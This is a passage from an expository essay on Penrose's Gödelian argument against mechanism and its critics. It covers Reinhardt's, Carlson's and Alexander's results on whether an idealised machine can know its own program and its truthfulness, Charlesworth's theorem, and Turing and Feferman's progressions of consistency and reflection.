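In McDermott's summary, Imperator shows MJC that if the robots embody an algorithm Q and are infallible, a certain sentence is true but they can never mark it as certainly true. MJC follows the reasoning but refuses to give up its belief that it is infallible, so it concludes that Imperator can't have built it the way he says he did. Penrose explains that MJC sees only one alternative, which is that God implanted a "Divine Algorithm" through the chance elements in its construction. MJC goes mad, and Imperator destroys it along with all the other robots.

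McDermott thought it would be much less traumatic for MJC to say, "I guess we must very occasionally make mistakes". The claim to infallibility could have been one of them. He also asked what grounds anyone would have for objecting if MJC put a ☆ on G(Q), since it had understood the argument for it. One good ground is that if Q really captures all of MJC's ☆s, then marking G(Q) makes it false.

Penrose replied that the dialogue was a *reductio ad absurdum*. He did not believe a computer could talk like MJC, and had assumed it only to derive a contradiction. He had left out the subject of errors because the dialogue was already long, and because a robot humble enough to admit serious mistakes would have changed the story. He said that his answer to McDermott's suggestion was elsewhere in the book.

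### Removing the mistaken ☆s

That answer starts from Penrose's assumption that mistaken ☆s are at least partly due to chance. A computation that ran M with every possible sequence of chance events would contain a population of robots, and it could discard any ☆ that most of them rejected. A few mistakes might remain, since there are infinitely many P-sentences, so Penrose argued that only a finite number of short P-sentences mattered.

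McDermott restated this part in a more general form and called it "quite ingenious". Suppose that mathematicians receive a problem of a certain length, asking whether some program halts on some input. They have 500 years to solve it and another 500 to look for mistakes, and no wrong answer ever survives. Suppose also that for longer problems, longer time limits work equally well. The argument then goes:

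1. For any length c, we can write a program that simulates the mathematicians on every problem up to that length, collects the answers that survive, and lists their logical consequences. Call this program the collector. When we give the collector the code of some program, it halts if its list includes "that program never halts when run on its own code".
2. The collector's text grows very slowly as c increases, since little in it changes except the number c. For a large enough c, the question "does the collector halt on its own code?" is therefore short enough to be one of the problems.
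3. As in Turing's argument, the collector can't halt on its own code. Its list would then include the false statement that it never halts, but the list contains only consequences of correct answers.
4. So "the collector never halts on its own code" is a truth about a short enough problem, but it is not among the answers that survive.

So a community can miss a truth even if its checking removes every mistake. Penrose concluded that anyone who blamed errors for the contradiction would have to believe in a "conspiracy" that prevented any computational procedure from removing the errors from a finite set of statements.

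McDermott accepted that the truth was missing, but not that people could easily supply it. They would need a program that simulates a whole community of mathematicians and its surroundings, and a proof that no wrong answer ever survives in that community. He doubted that anyone could prove this. Penrose complained that McDermott had digressed, since robot builders would have to know M even if they could not understand the finished product. His reply fairly answers the point about the program, but knowing how the robots were trained does not show that every ☆ that passes the filter is true.

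### Trusting one's own program

Penrose continued to defend the argument, including in a 2006 address for Gödel's centenary. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, most philosophers and logicians find such arguments unconvincing but agree less about what is wrong with them.

McDermott objected to the move from "I am F" to "F is sound". A person can believe that a program produces all their conclusions without believing that the conclusions are all true. He wrote that if someone showed him a program listing that supposedly embodied him, he would have no reason to think it was always right, "quite the contrary!"

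Penrose replied that F stands for the methods of proof that the mathematical community can in principle use, not for anyone's personal program. He thought that doubting those methods would undermine science as well as mathematics.

This reply works well if F is a short list of familiar methods. If F were PA, few mathematicians would hesitate at step 2. But F has to capture everything people could ever prove, so it may be more like the simulated brain Chalmers described. A mathematician can trust every proof she has checked without having any view about the endless output of a program she can't understand. For the robot, this is more than a matter of caution, because Löb's theorem implies that a consistent robot that reasons in Q will lack the general trust that step 3 of its argument requires.

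In 1998, Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that Penrose's arguments shift between precise and imprecise senses of their main terms. For example, mathematicians' methods are "sound" in an everyday sense because mathematicians are careful and correct their mistakes. Gödel's theorem has a much stricter requirement, that none of the infinitely many P-sentences F proves is false. "I am F" has a similar problem, because F is an exact set of statements, while "what people can in principle prove" may have no exact boundary. If it has none, no F will match it exactly, but the mismatch would result only from vagueness and would not show that mathematicians do anything a computer can't.

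McDermott also doubted that unassailability could be both informal and accurate. Penrose had already replied that this conflict was what his argument was meant to show. If people can guarantee that a set of rules is sound, they can also guarantee the Gödel sentence for those rules, so no set of rules captures everything they can guarantee. But this assumes that people can guarantee the soundness of whichever rules they actually follow.

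### Knowing that one is sound

Chalmers also thought the mistake was in the claim to soundness. His version of the argument began with "I know that I am F", so it led only to the conclusion that nobody can know which formal system they are. He thought even this conclusion would seriously threaten AI, because it would mean that we could not discover our own program even empirically. But his argument about the sentence D derives a contradiction from self-trust without supposing "I am F".

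Penrose replied that he needed to assume only "I am F", not "I know that I am F". His conclusion was therefore the stronger one that we are not identical to any knowable formal system, whether or not we might come to believe we are.

Penrose was right about which supposition he needed. Stern translated the argument into logical notation line by line, and the supposition throughout is only that F proves exactly what is absolutely provable. But the argument also requires factivity for absolute provability at step 2 and the labelling rule at step 5. By Montague's theorem, these two principles contradict each other even without the supposition "I am F". The contradiction at step 6 is therefore no reason to reject that supposition, and Chalmers's objection still holds after Penrose's correction.

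Stern also tried replacing the labelling rule with the rule that once the reasoner has proved something, F proves it. This avoids Montague's contradiction, and the argument still reaches step 7. But the reasoner can use the new rule only if she knows that F is the system she is reasoning in. The argument then shows that she can't both be F and know that she is, which is the weaker conclusion that Chalmers drew.

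Penrose's other defence, restricting the label to P-sentences, does not rescue the mathematician's version of the argument. At step 5 she says that F proves "if I am F, then G(F′)", which is not a P-sentence because it mentions what people can prove. Step 3 has the same problem. F′ proves a P-sentence S whenever F proves "if I am F, then S", so trusting F′ about S means trusting F about a sentence that is not a P-sentence.

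The robots' version is better in this respect because the sentence they mark with the conditional ☆, G(Q), is a P-sentence that doesn't include the supposition about M. But they need a separate premise that the conditional ☆ is reliable. If M really built the robots, that premise can't be true while they mark every P-sentence they derive from the supposition. As before, the designers can build robots that don't accept the premise, so the contradiction doesn't show that M is impossible.

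### The hidden notion of truth

The logician Per Lindström judged the new argument inconclusive in 2001. Two years later, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro suggested that it relied on unrestricted notions of both truth and knowability, which would make its premises inconsistent.

"F is sound" means that everything F proves is true. Some of the things F proves are about what people can prove, and some may be about truth itself. Stern therefore wrote out a second version of the argument with an explicit symbol for truth. It needs three principles about truth, as well as its principles about absolute provability:

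- (a) If A, then "A" is true. The mathematician uses this at step 3 to go from supposing that she is F to the truth of the axiom "I am F".
- (b) If "if A, then B" and "A" are both true, then "B" is true. She needs this because F′ contains everything that follows from F and the new axiom.
- (c) An arithmetical sentence is true exactly when what it says is the case. She needs this to get from the truth of what F′ proves to G(F′) itself.

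Together the principles are inconsistent, though each sounds harmless. The proof uses a sentence λ that is equivalent to "λ is not true", as in the proof of Tarski's theorem. With (a), one can derive that λ and not-λ are both true. "0 = 1" follows logically from these two sentences, so (a) and (b) imply that it is also true, and (c) then gives 0 = 1.

Stern then limited some of the principles to sentences that don't mention truth. This stops λ from leading to a contradiction, but a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not absolutely provable" leads to one instead. He concluded that there seems to be no consistent theory in which the argument works as Penrose presented it.

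### Koellner's system DTK

Koellner looked for a consistent theory that was rich enough to state the argument. Its notion of absolute provability had to be type-free, because step 5 applies it to a statement that contains "I am F". Its notion of truth also had to be type-free, because the idealised mathematician knows that whatever she proves is true. That principle is itself one of the things she knows, so the notion of truth must apply to statements about truth.

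Koellner started from DT, a theory of truth that Feferman published in 2008. In DT, a sentence is determinate if either it or its negation is true, and the usual laws of truth apply only to determinate sentences. All the sentences of ordinary arithmetic are determinate, but the liar sentence λ is not. Koellner's theory, DTK, adds principles for absolute provability, which it can treat as a predicate without producing Montague's contradiction.

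Koellner proved that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of DTK, so Gödel's claim to have established it still holds in this richer setting. Penrose's argument fails there because two of its steps are illegitimate. Step 3 goes from "I am F" to "'I am F' is true", and step 5 goes from having proved "if I am F, then G(F′)" to the absolute provability of that statement. DTK allows these steps only for determinate sentences, and Koellner held that neither sentence is determinate. "I am F" compares what F proves with what people can prove across the whole language, including sentences like λ.

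Koellner also proved that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction, even when both halves concern only arithmetical statements. So as long as DTK is the agreed framework, no better argument from the incompleteness theorems will show whether the mind can be mechanised.

Koellner went further and suggested that the two halves may themselves be absolutely undecidable, or else too indefinite to have an answer. The independence results support this suggestion only to the extent that DTK contains all the relevant principles. Someone could still settle the question by proposing a new principle about truth or proof, but they would have to give independent reasons for accepting it.

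Corradini and Galvan (2022) replied to Koellner's diagnosis in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*. They argue that if "I am F" concerns only arithmetical statements, the sentences at steps 3 and 5 are determinate after all and both steps become legitimate. They accept that the repaired argument shows only that, if a formal system proves every arithmetical truth people can know, people also know some truth outside arithmetic that the system cannot prove. They concede that this is less than Penrose wanted, because it does not rule out such a system.

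Every P-sentence is arithmetical, so even this more favourable reading does not rule out a single program that puts a ☆ on every P-sentence people can in principle establish, and on no false ones.

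## What a machine can consistently know about its own label

Nobody has settled whether some program matches everything people can prove, but a program certainly produces a robot's ☆s, and somebody could show the robot that program's code. Logicians have worked out fairly precisely what the robot could then believe about its label without contradicting itself.

### Knowing machines

In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, Alexander (2018) imagines asking a machine to list everything it knows. We keep only the statements in the language of arithmetic, extended by an operator K for "I know that". This K is different from the earlier K, which was the set of absolutely provable statements. A program can print the list, so logicians can study it without deciding whether the machine is conscious or really knows anything. If we read K as the truth-label, K(A) means that the sentence A carries the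 ☆.

A knowing machine meets five conditions:

1. It knows every logical truth.
2. If it knows "if A, then B" and it knows A, then it knows B.
3. It knows the axioms of PA.
4. It knows that conditions 1 to 3 hold of it.
5. Whatever it knows is true.

Condition 5 is factivity, so a knowing machine's label has its intended meaning by definition. But condition 4 covers only the first three conditions, so the machine may be factive without knowing it.

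These conditions describe an idealised machine that knows infinitely many axioms and all their consequences. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, compares such an agent to an intelligent system abandoned in an empty room with nothing to do but list theorems.

### Reinhardt's impossibility result

There are two more things we might want the machine to know:

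- **Its own truthfulness.** For every sentence A, it knows "if K(A), then A".
- **Its own code.** For one particular number e and every sentence A, it knows "K(A) if and only if program e prints A".

In the mid-1980s the logician William Reinhardt proved that no knowing machine can know both. Alexander's simplified proof uses a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "program e never prints D".

1. By the belief about the code, K(D) holds exactly when program e prints D, which is exactly when D is false.
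2. Suppose that D is false. Then K(D) holds, and by factivity D is true. So D can't be false, and we have proved D.
3. This proof used some axioms of PA, one instance of factivity and one instance of the belief about the code. The machine knows all of these and can follow the proof, so it knows D.
4. Then program e prints D, and D is false after all.

The earlier case of program M showed that neither an operator nor a restriction to P-sentences protects a robot that trusts its ☆s and knows which program prints them.

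Only step 3 requires the machine to know that it is truthful, not just to be truthful. Alexander points out that Reinhardt's version made this requirement implicitly. In effect, it listed factivity before the condition that the machine knows the preceding conditions. With the order reversed, there are two ways to avoid the contradiction.

### A machine that knows its own code

In the first, the machine knows which program it is but doesn't know that it is truthful. Such a machine may seem hard to build, because telling a machine "you are program 5" gives it a new axiom. It will then print more than before, and will probably no longer be program 5.

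Alexander solves this problem with Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem. Suppose a mechanical recipe turns the number of any program into the number of another program. The theorem guarantees that for at least one number e, program e and the program the recipe makes from it print exactly the same things.

1. For each number n, let T(n) be a set of axioms containing PA, conditions 1 to 4, and "K(A) if and only if program n prints A" for every sentence A. T(n) also states that the machine knows each of these axioms. It does not include factivity.
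2. A program can print everything that follows from T(n), and there is a mechanical way to write that program once we have n. Let f(n) be its number.
3. For most numbers n, the claim in T(n) about program n is simply wrong. But by the recursion theorem there is a number e for which programs e and f(e) print the same sentences.
4. So program e prints exactly what follows from T(e), including the statements that identify the machine as program e. Let the machine know exactly these sentences.

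The machine is still factive. Its axioms are all true when K(A) is read as "A follows from T(e)". The axioms of PA are true, the conditions about logic hold because anything that follows from consequences of T(e) also follows from T(e), and the choice of e makes the belief about the code true. Logical deduction preserves truth, so everything the machine knows is true.

We have just proved something about the machine that it can't know about itself. The proof relies on the idea of truth for every sentence in the machine's language, which the machine can't define, by Tarski's theorem. Its designers also can't simply add factivity to T(n), because they would then have to check that this axiom is true as well. It is true only if everything that follows from the axioms is true, which is what the check was meant to establish.

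*A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2018) extends the construction to a richer language, where the machine also knows that whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. The three facts behind Löb's theorem now hold for K, and because the machine can replace K with "program e prints", the rest of Löb's proof also works. The machine can therefore know "if K(S), then S" only when it already knows S. In particular, it can't know that it will never put a ☆ on "0 = 1".

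Alexander thinks a machine like this could still be useful in the real world. He also rejects saying that it merely "believes" things, because that would imply it might assert falsehoods, and we know it won't.

### A machine that knows only that it is some program

The other consistent option is for the machine to know that it is truthful and that it is some program, without knowing which program. The previous machine satisfies "there is a program that the machine knows to be its own", while this one satisfies only "the machine knows that there is a program that is its own". Similarly, a raffle organiser can know that one of the tickets will win without knowing which one.

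Reinhardt stated both claims separately for each property. Alexander's example is the property "the xth Turing machine runs for ever". Here the weaker claim is that a robot that marks P-sentences knows that some program lists the numbers x for which it marks "the xth Turing machine runs for ever". Reinhardt called the weaker claim the strong mechanistic thesis when it is made for every property that the language can express. He conjectured that a machine could know this thesis along with its own truthfulness, and Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000.

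A machine that knows only that it is truthful is much easier to build. Alexander builds one by reading K(A) as "A is true and follows from the axioms". Factivity is then true by definition, so it can safely be one of the axioms. The other axioms are also true, so everything that follows from the axioms is true. The words "is true and" are therefore unnecessary, and the machine knows exactly what follows from the axioms, which a program can list.

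This method becomes circular when we add "I am some program". To check the new axiom, we need to know that a program can list what the machine knows. A program can list everything that follows from the axioms, but the machine knows only the consequences that are also true, and those might be harder to list. We can ignore the difference only after showing that all the axioms are true, including the new one. If we instead read K(A) as just "A follows from the axioms", the new axiom is easy to check, but factivity is hard to check.

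Carlson broke the circle by dividing knowledge into stages. Roughly, the machine's knowledge at each stage concerns only earlier stages, so he could establish truthfulness one stage at a time. The stages are numbered by ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, followed by ω·2. Much later comes ε₀, the first ordinal after ω, ω to the power ω, ω to the power of that, and so on. Alexander (2018), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, explains that the machine's knowledge "collapses" at multiples of ε₀. The machine knows the same statements at one multiple as at the next, provided the statements mention only stages before the first of the two. This allowed Carlson to drop the stage numbers and return to a single K.

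Alexander gives a more elementary proof that goes only as far as ω·ω. His machine still knows that it is truthful and that it is some program, but it knows less about its own reasoning. For example, it no longer knows in every case that it concludes B when it knows both A and "if A, then B".

A machine that knows it is truthful can't identify its own program, even if the program is short. Carlson's axioms fit on half a page, and any competent programmer could write a program that prints their consequences. The machine could study that program and prove a good deal about it, but it can't know that the sentences the program prints are the ones the machine knows. Its ignorance doesn't come from the complexity of its code, although Gödel's loophole and Penrose's robots both suggested a program too complicated for its owner to understand.

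The philosopher Paul Benacerraf had informally suggested something like this in 1967, in reply to J. R. Lucas's argument that Gödel's theorem shows that people are not machines. Benacerraf thought the theorem showed at most that if I am a machine, I can't find out which one. Carlson's theorem shows that at least an idealised machine can consistently be in this position, even while knowing that it is a machine. But Alexander's result shows that a machine could know its own code if it gave up the knowledge that it is truthful, so being a machine does not by itself prevent self-knowledge.

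### A robot reads its own listing

Suppose a robot reasons like Carlson's machine and puts a ☆ on everything it knows. An engineer gives it the code for program e and tells it, "This prints everything you mark with a ☆."

If the robot accepts this as a new axiom, its ☆s will change and the listing may be out of date. So the engineer has to supply the listing of a robot that already accepts that listing. The recursion theorem shows that this is possible. The weaker claim "I am some program" doesn't have this problem. In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander (2020) proves that it remains true whatever else we add to the machine's axioms, provided that a program can still list them.

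The robot works out the sentence D for the listing and proves "if program e prints my ☆s, then D". It can't always decide what to do next by checking whether the program is consistent, because no program can decide this for every listing, as *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* shows. If one could, we could write a second program that goes through all the programs, picks out the consistent ones, and uses Gödel's method to print, for each, a true sentence that it fails to prove. This second program would print only truths, so it would be consistent and would have to examine itself. It would then have to print a sentence that it does not print. In any case, if the rules the robot reasons with are consistent, it can't prove that they are.

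So the robot has to give up one of the beliefs or accept the contradiction. The table assumes that its other axioms are true.

| What the robot does | Intended meaning | Procedural meaning | Confidence meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the listing and goes on trusting its ☆s | Lost, because it marks every sentence | A program still prints the ☆s, but they distinguish nothing | It is certain of everything, including contradictions |
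| Accepts the listing and stops trusting its ☆s | Kept, but the robot doesn't know this | Kept, and the robot knows the program | It is certain of each marked statement, but not that a ☆ guarantees truth |
| Goes on trusting its ☆s and doesn't accept the listing | Kept, and for each sentence the robot knows that a ☆ would make it true | Kept, but the robot knows only that there is some program | It is certain of the marked statements and of the ☆ |

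In the last row, the robot doesn't have to conclude that the engineer's account is false, as Penrose's MJC did with its builder's account. That conclusion is a mistake if program e really does print the robot's ☆s. A truthful robot will put a ☆ on neither "program e prints my ☆s" nor its negation. The engineer knows that the robot is truthful and that the listing is right, and can therefore see that D is true.

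Designers who care only about the intended meaning could accept either of the last two rows, but the choice affects what the robot can do. Suppose a real robot, with limited memory, finds an old ☆ on a theorem whose proof it has lost. A robot that trusts its ☆s can use the theorem, but one that has given up this trust has to prove it again. On the other hand, a robot that knows its program can predict its own marks and study how it produces them.

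### Predicates, false beliefs and probable code

Real robots do not know every consequence of what they know, so an inconsistency can be harmless in practice. Alexander describes himself as a mathematician who accepts the usual axioms, believes the four-colour theorem on the authority of Appel and Haken, and is confident that he will never discover a proof of it. If he also claims not to know the theorem, his position is strictly inconsistent, because an ideal reasoner with his axioms would know it. But he expects he could work this way all his life without ever stating a contradiction. A robot with its own listing can't rely on this, because although D contains a very large number, the proof of D takes only a few lines, and a robot that could follow this section could follow the proof.

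If the label is a predicate, which applies to the code numbers of sentences, Carlson's way out no longer works, because by Montague's theorem a machine can't consistently know its own truthfulness even if it knows nothing about its own program. Alexander's way out still works. He left a predicate version of his construction to later work, but ordinary arithmetic gives a simple example. Suppose a machine reasons in PA and its label is defined as "derivable in PA". The machine knows exactly which program lists its marked statements, and those statements are all true, but by Löb's theorem it can't know that they are all true.

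The robot can become certain of a contradiction even if some of its beliefs are false. Suppose K means only "I am certain that", we no longer assume factivity actually holds for the robot, and the engineer gives it a different robot's listing. If the robot believes both in its own truthfulness and in the listing, it will still prove D by the first three steps, because they need only its beliefs. If it also notices that it is certain of D, it will infer from the listing that program e prints D, which amounts to not-D. It is then certain of both D and not-D, even though the listing is wrong. Richmond Thomason proved in 1980 that the listing isn't needed if K is a predicate. A reasoner that knows some arithmetic, notices its own beliefs, and believes of every sentence "if I believe it, it is true" will end up believing every sentence.

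The robot might also treat the listing as very probable. Suppose it is 99% sure that program e prints its ☆s, and a ☆ requires certainty. It can then put a ☆ on "if program e prints my ☆s, then D", give D a probability of at least 99%, and leave D unmarked. This is consistent, and it may be how a robot would normally learn about its program, since an engineer's word and test runs are not a proof.

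However, the problem comes back if designers lower the standard and have the robot mark any sentence that is at least 95% probable. Suppose the robot always knows which sentences it will mark.

- If it won't mark D, then D is true unless the listing is wrong. D is at least 99% probable, so the rule requires a ☆.
- If it will mark D, then D is false unless the listing is wrong. D is at most 1% probable, so the rule forbids a ☆.

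No robot can follow this rule. The robot has to be unsure what it will mark, or the rule has to allow exceptions.

The robot could instead be merely confident that its ☆s are reliable. Alexander draws on a distinction that Gödel made in 1951 between objective and subjective mathematics. An argument from outside mathematics, such as an empirical one, might convince a mathematician that mathematics is sound, even if the mathematician doubts that anyone could prove it mathematically. A robot could likewise treat its good record as evidence that its ☆s are reliable. It would have to avoid using this conviction as a premise for further ☆s, because that would put it back in the first row of the table.

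### Doing without perfect consistency

These results all concern machines that accept every consequence of what they know, so a single contradiction puts a ☆ on every sentence. People aren't like this. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth*, gives the example of a colleague who once said that 91 is prime and then that it is not. Nobody would conclude that this colleague is committed to every falsehood in arithmetic. Alan Turing made a related point in 1947: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

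Charlesworth therefore proved a version of Gödel's disjunction that does not assume consistency. His agent can be a person, a computer or a group of either. It receives questions about whether a given program halts, and for each it can choose "halts", choose "never halts", or give no answer. Its answers don't have to follow from one another. Most of them may be wrong, and it may even give opposite answers about the same program when the program's code number is different. The theorem is that for any such agent, at least one of the following is true:

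- No software can accurately reproduce the agent's answers.
- There is a particular halting question for which the agent does not choose the true answer.

If both were false, the software would choose the right answer to every halting question, which Turing proved impossible.

Charlesworth first considers asking the agent about one statement at a time and looking for a truth that it fails to accept. An agent that called every statement true would never fail this test, and a simple program could imitate it. Requiring a choice between "halts" and "never halts" exposes such an agent.

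Charlesworth adds that the probabilities a person reasonably assigns to the two alternatives must add up to at least 1. Someone who is 80% sure that software could reproduce their answers should be at least 80% sure that there is a halting question they won't get right. This uncertainty doesn't arise for a robot that runs on software, because the first alternative is false.

A mechanical procedure can also construct the question from the robot's program. Let P be a program that asks the robot whether P halts, and then does the opposite of the robot's answer. If the robot answers "never halts", P halts. If it answers "halts", P runs for ever. If the robot gives no answer, P waits for ever, so the true answer is "never halts", and the robot has not given it.

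A robot with its own listing could construct P. If it trusted its answers never to be wrong, it would reason that it will leave the question unanswered and that P therefore never halts. If it then gave that answer, P would halt, making the answer false. A knowing machine that made this mistake would end up putting a ☆ on everything. Charlesworth's agent doesn't have to accept the consequences of its answers, so its mistake could remain isolated.

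The robot could also avoid the mistake. Let Q be a program that halts only if the robot eventually answers the question about P. The robot could put a ☆ on "Q never halts" and leave the question about P unanswered. Both programs would then run for ever, and the ☆ would mark a true statement. But "Q never halts" implies that P never halts either, and the robot would have to avoid drawing that conclusion.

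## How the meaning can drift as a system extends itself

A robot that keeps learning will add axioms and revise its methods of proof, but its printouts will still use the same ☆. Semantic drift is a change in what a label marks, or in the standard a machine uses to apply it, while the symbol stays the same.

### More marks, new standards and new words

In the mildest kind of drift, the machine marks more statements under the same standard. Suppose ☆ means "derivable in PA", and the machine works through PA's proofs in order of length. This year's list of marked sentences will be longer than last year's, but every added sentence already met the standard last year, when the machine had not yet reached its proof.

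The standard can also change. In the 1890s Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on a system in which every condition determines a collection. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that this leads to a contradiction, because the collection of everything that is not a member of itself is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. McDermott quotes Penrose's suggestion that mathematicians have since become more cautious about what they regard as unassailably true. If robots went through a similar episode, their archive would contain ☆s from before and after it, and nobody could tell from the symbol which standard a statement had met.

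Finally, the words inside a marked statement can change their meaning. The philosopher Imre Lakatos traced an example in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). Leonhard Euler had noticed that the number of corners of a polyhedron, minus its edges, plus its faces, is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But if a polyhedron is any solid with flat faces, a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a square picture frame with mitred corners can give 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Some mathematicians responded by redefining "polyhedron" to exclude such solids. The statement "every polyhedron satisfies Euler's formula" is false under the broad definition and true under a suitably narrow one, so a ☆ on it could have gone from wrong to right without any change to the symbol or the sentence. Editing a definition in a library of formal proofs can have the same effect, so Comparator, the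 strict checker for Lean proofs, requires identical definitions.

A label can drift without losing its intended meaning. If a machine that reasons in PA adds a true axiom, its standard for applying the label changes, but it still labels only truths. The designers need a way to tell such additions from harmful ones, and an obvious test is whether the new axiom leads to a contradiction.

### Why consistency is not enough

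The system N, formed by adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA, passes this test. It was the earlier example of a consistent system that proves falsehoods. The added axiom means that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1.

For each particular number, N also proves that this number does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1, since PA can check any single case. So N proves that some number has a property, and also proves of each particular number that it lacks the property. These theorems don't yield a contradiction, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the denials. Logicians call a system 1-consistent if it never does this with a property that a computer can check. As Feferman explains, a system containing PA is 1-consistent exactly when every computation it proves to halt does halt.

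N also proves a falsehood about its own proofs. N contains PA, so if PA were inconsistent, N would be too. This inference can be made within N, so N proves "N is inconsistent". A machine whose ☆ means "derivable in N" would put a ☆ on the claim that "0 = 1" carries a ☆, without ever putting one on "0 = 1" itself.

Searching for contradictions in N would not expose the error, because N has none. Searching through PA's proofs would not expose it either, because N's axiom sets no limit on how far away PA's contradiction is, so finding none in a million years is compatible with the axiom. Running a computation can refute a false P-sentence, but not a false claim that the computation halts. Refuting such a claim requires an argument that the computation never halts, which in this case means an argument that PA is consistent.

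If a machine accepted any axiom that led to no contradiction, it could therefore add either "PA is consistent" or "PA is inconsistent" to PA. Checking for contradictions would not show which one is true.

The error does lead to a contradiction if the machine later adds the axiom "N is consistent". Because N contains PA, the new axiom implies that PA is consistent, which contradicts N's special axiom. Feferman used this example against Penrose, who had written that adding the Gödel sentence of a consistent system always produces another consistent system. The addition is safe if the original system is 1-consistent, because the new system is then 1-consistent too. In N's case, however, the machine could not tell from the contradiction which axiom to give up. It could drop the new axiom and go on as before.

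### Adding consistency again and again

Logicians understand one form of self-extension particularly well. It starts with PA and adds the axiom "PA is consistent" to get PA₁, then adds "PA₁ is consistent" to get PA₂, and so on. Since PA is sound, it is consistent, so the first new axiom is true and PA₁ is sound. The same reasoning applies at each later step. By Gödel's second theorem, each new system also proves something the previous one could not. A machine that extended itself this way would change its standard at every step, but its label would keep its intended meaning.

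In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Alan Turing continued this process past the finite stages to see how far it could go. The first system after them, PA_ω, contains everything in PA, PA₁, PA₂ and so on. It doesn't prove its own consistency either, so the next system, PA_ω+1, should add "PA_ω is consistent".

To write that axiom in the language of arithmetic, the machine has to describe PA_ω. Because PA_ω has infinitely many added axioms, the description must refer to a program that lists them, and many different programs list the same ones. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, points out that the simple recipe therefore doesn't determine what PA_ω+1 is. As Feferman's two descriptions of PA's axioms showed, consistency statements for the same axioms can differ in strength.

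So beyond the finite stages, the machine needs a name for each stage as well as a rule for moving to the next one. In a scheme due to Stephen Kleene, there are three sorts of name:

- There is a name for the starting point.
- From any name, one can form a name for the stage immediately after it.
- From the number of a program that prints names, one can form a name for the limit of the stages it prints. The limit's system contains everything in their systems.

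A name of the last sort is legitimate only if the program always prints legitimate names and the stages keep going up. You can't check this by inspecting the name, because it depends on what the program prints for infinitely many inputs.

### How to hide a truth in a name

Turing proved that for every true P-sentence, there is a legitimate name for stage ω + 1, just past the finite stages, whose system proves that sentence. This seems to escape incompleteness. If the Goldbach search never halts, a machine could prove that it never halts by assuming only that its earlier systems are trustworthy.

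The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a short proof, applied here to Goldbach's conjecture. Program e takes a number n and checks whether every even number above 2 and up to n is the sum of two primes. If so, e prints the usual name for stage n. If not, e prints the name for the stage immediately after the limit of its own list, which it can do because a program can refer to its own number. Let L be the system at the limit of e's list, and let L⁺ be L together with "L is consistent".

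1. Reason in PA, and suppose that Goldbach's conjecture is false. Then from some point on, e prints the name of L⁺.
2. L contains everything in the systems on e's list, so it contains L⁺, including the axiom "L is consistent".
3. So L proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem L is inconsistent.
4. PA has now proved "if L is consistent, Goldbach's conjecture is true".
5. L⁺ contains PA and has "L is consistent" as an axiom. So L⁺ proves Goldbach's conjecture.

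If the conjecture is true, e prints the ordinary names for 0, 1, 2 and so on. L then has exactly the axioms of PA_ω, and L⁺ is a legitimate version of PA_ω+1. But the five steps don't assume the conjecture. If it is false, L⁺ is inconsistent and so proves every statement, including the conjecture. The proof is therefore no evidence for the conjecture by itself. You would also need to know that the name is legitimate, and you can know that only if you know that e never finds a counterexample.

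The proof doesn't use the axioms stating that PA, PA₁ and the other finite stages are consistent. The encyclopedia notes that an odd description of PA itself would give the same result in a single step. This description would list the axioms as "the usual axioms of PA, and also 0 = 1 if Goldbach's conjecture is false". If the conjecture is true, this picks out only the usual axioms, but the statement that the axioms so described are consistent immediately implies the conjecture. The proof needs stage ω + 1 only because Kleene's names don't allow an odd description any earlier.

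Turing recognised this at once and wrote that "this completeness theorem as usual is of no value". He gave the example of Fermat's last theorem, which was then unproved. If the theorem is true, his method yields a proof, but anyone who accepts the name used in that proof has already assumed the theorem.

The danger for a robot is accepting an illegitimate name that looks legitimate. If e checks Pólya's conjecture about prime factors instead of Goldbach's, it prints the ordinary names for every input up to 906,150,256 but goes wrong at the next one. A robot that examined the first 900 million names and accepted the limit would have adopted an inconsistent system, in which it could prove any sentence.

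### Feferman's extension to all of arithmetic

Turing hoped to cover a larger class of truths, those of the form "for every number x there is a number y such that…". An example is the twin prime conjecture, that beyond every number there is another pair of primes that differ by 2.

Consistency statements are too weak for this, and so is a natural strengthening of them called local reflection. A reflection principle is a statement, inside a system, that what some system proves is true. Local reflection for a system F adds, for each sentence A separately, the axiom "if F proves A, then A". Feferman showed in 1962 that repeating this step proves only what follows from PA together with all the true P-sentences. If F does not prove A, then "F does not prove A" is a true P-sentence, and the new axiom follows from it. If F proves A, the new axiom follows from A, which was already available at the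 earlier stage.

For each property φ that arithmetic can express, uniform reflection adds the claim "for every number n, if F proves φ(n), then φ(n)". Feferman proved that repeating this stronger step along suitable names can reach every true sentence of arithmetic at some stage below ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

His proof is notoriously intricate. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give simpler ones, and in one of them it is easy to see where the truth gets in:

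1. From any arithmetical sentence S, construct a program that arranges numbers in a certain order. The construction ensures that the order has no infinite descending sequence if and only if S is true.
2. Use positions in this order as names for stages. By repeating uniform reflection along it, and once more at the end, one reaches a system that proves the principle of induction along the order.
3. PA together with this principle proves S.

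The sentence S is again hidden in the name, because an order with an infinite descending sequence is not a legitimate list of stages. The encyclopedia makes the same point about Feferman's original proof, where recognising that a name is legitimate is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true.

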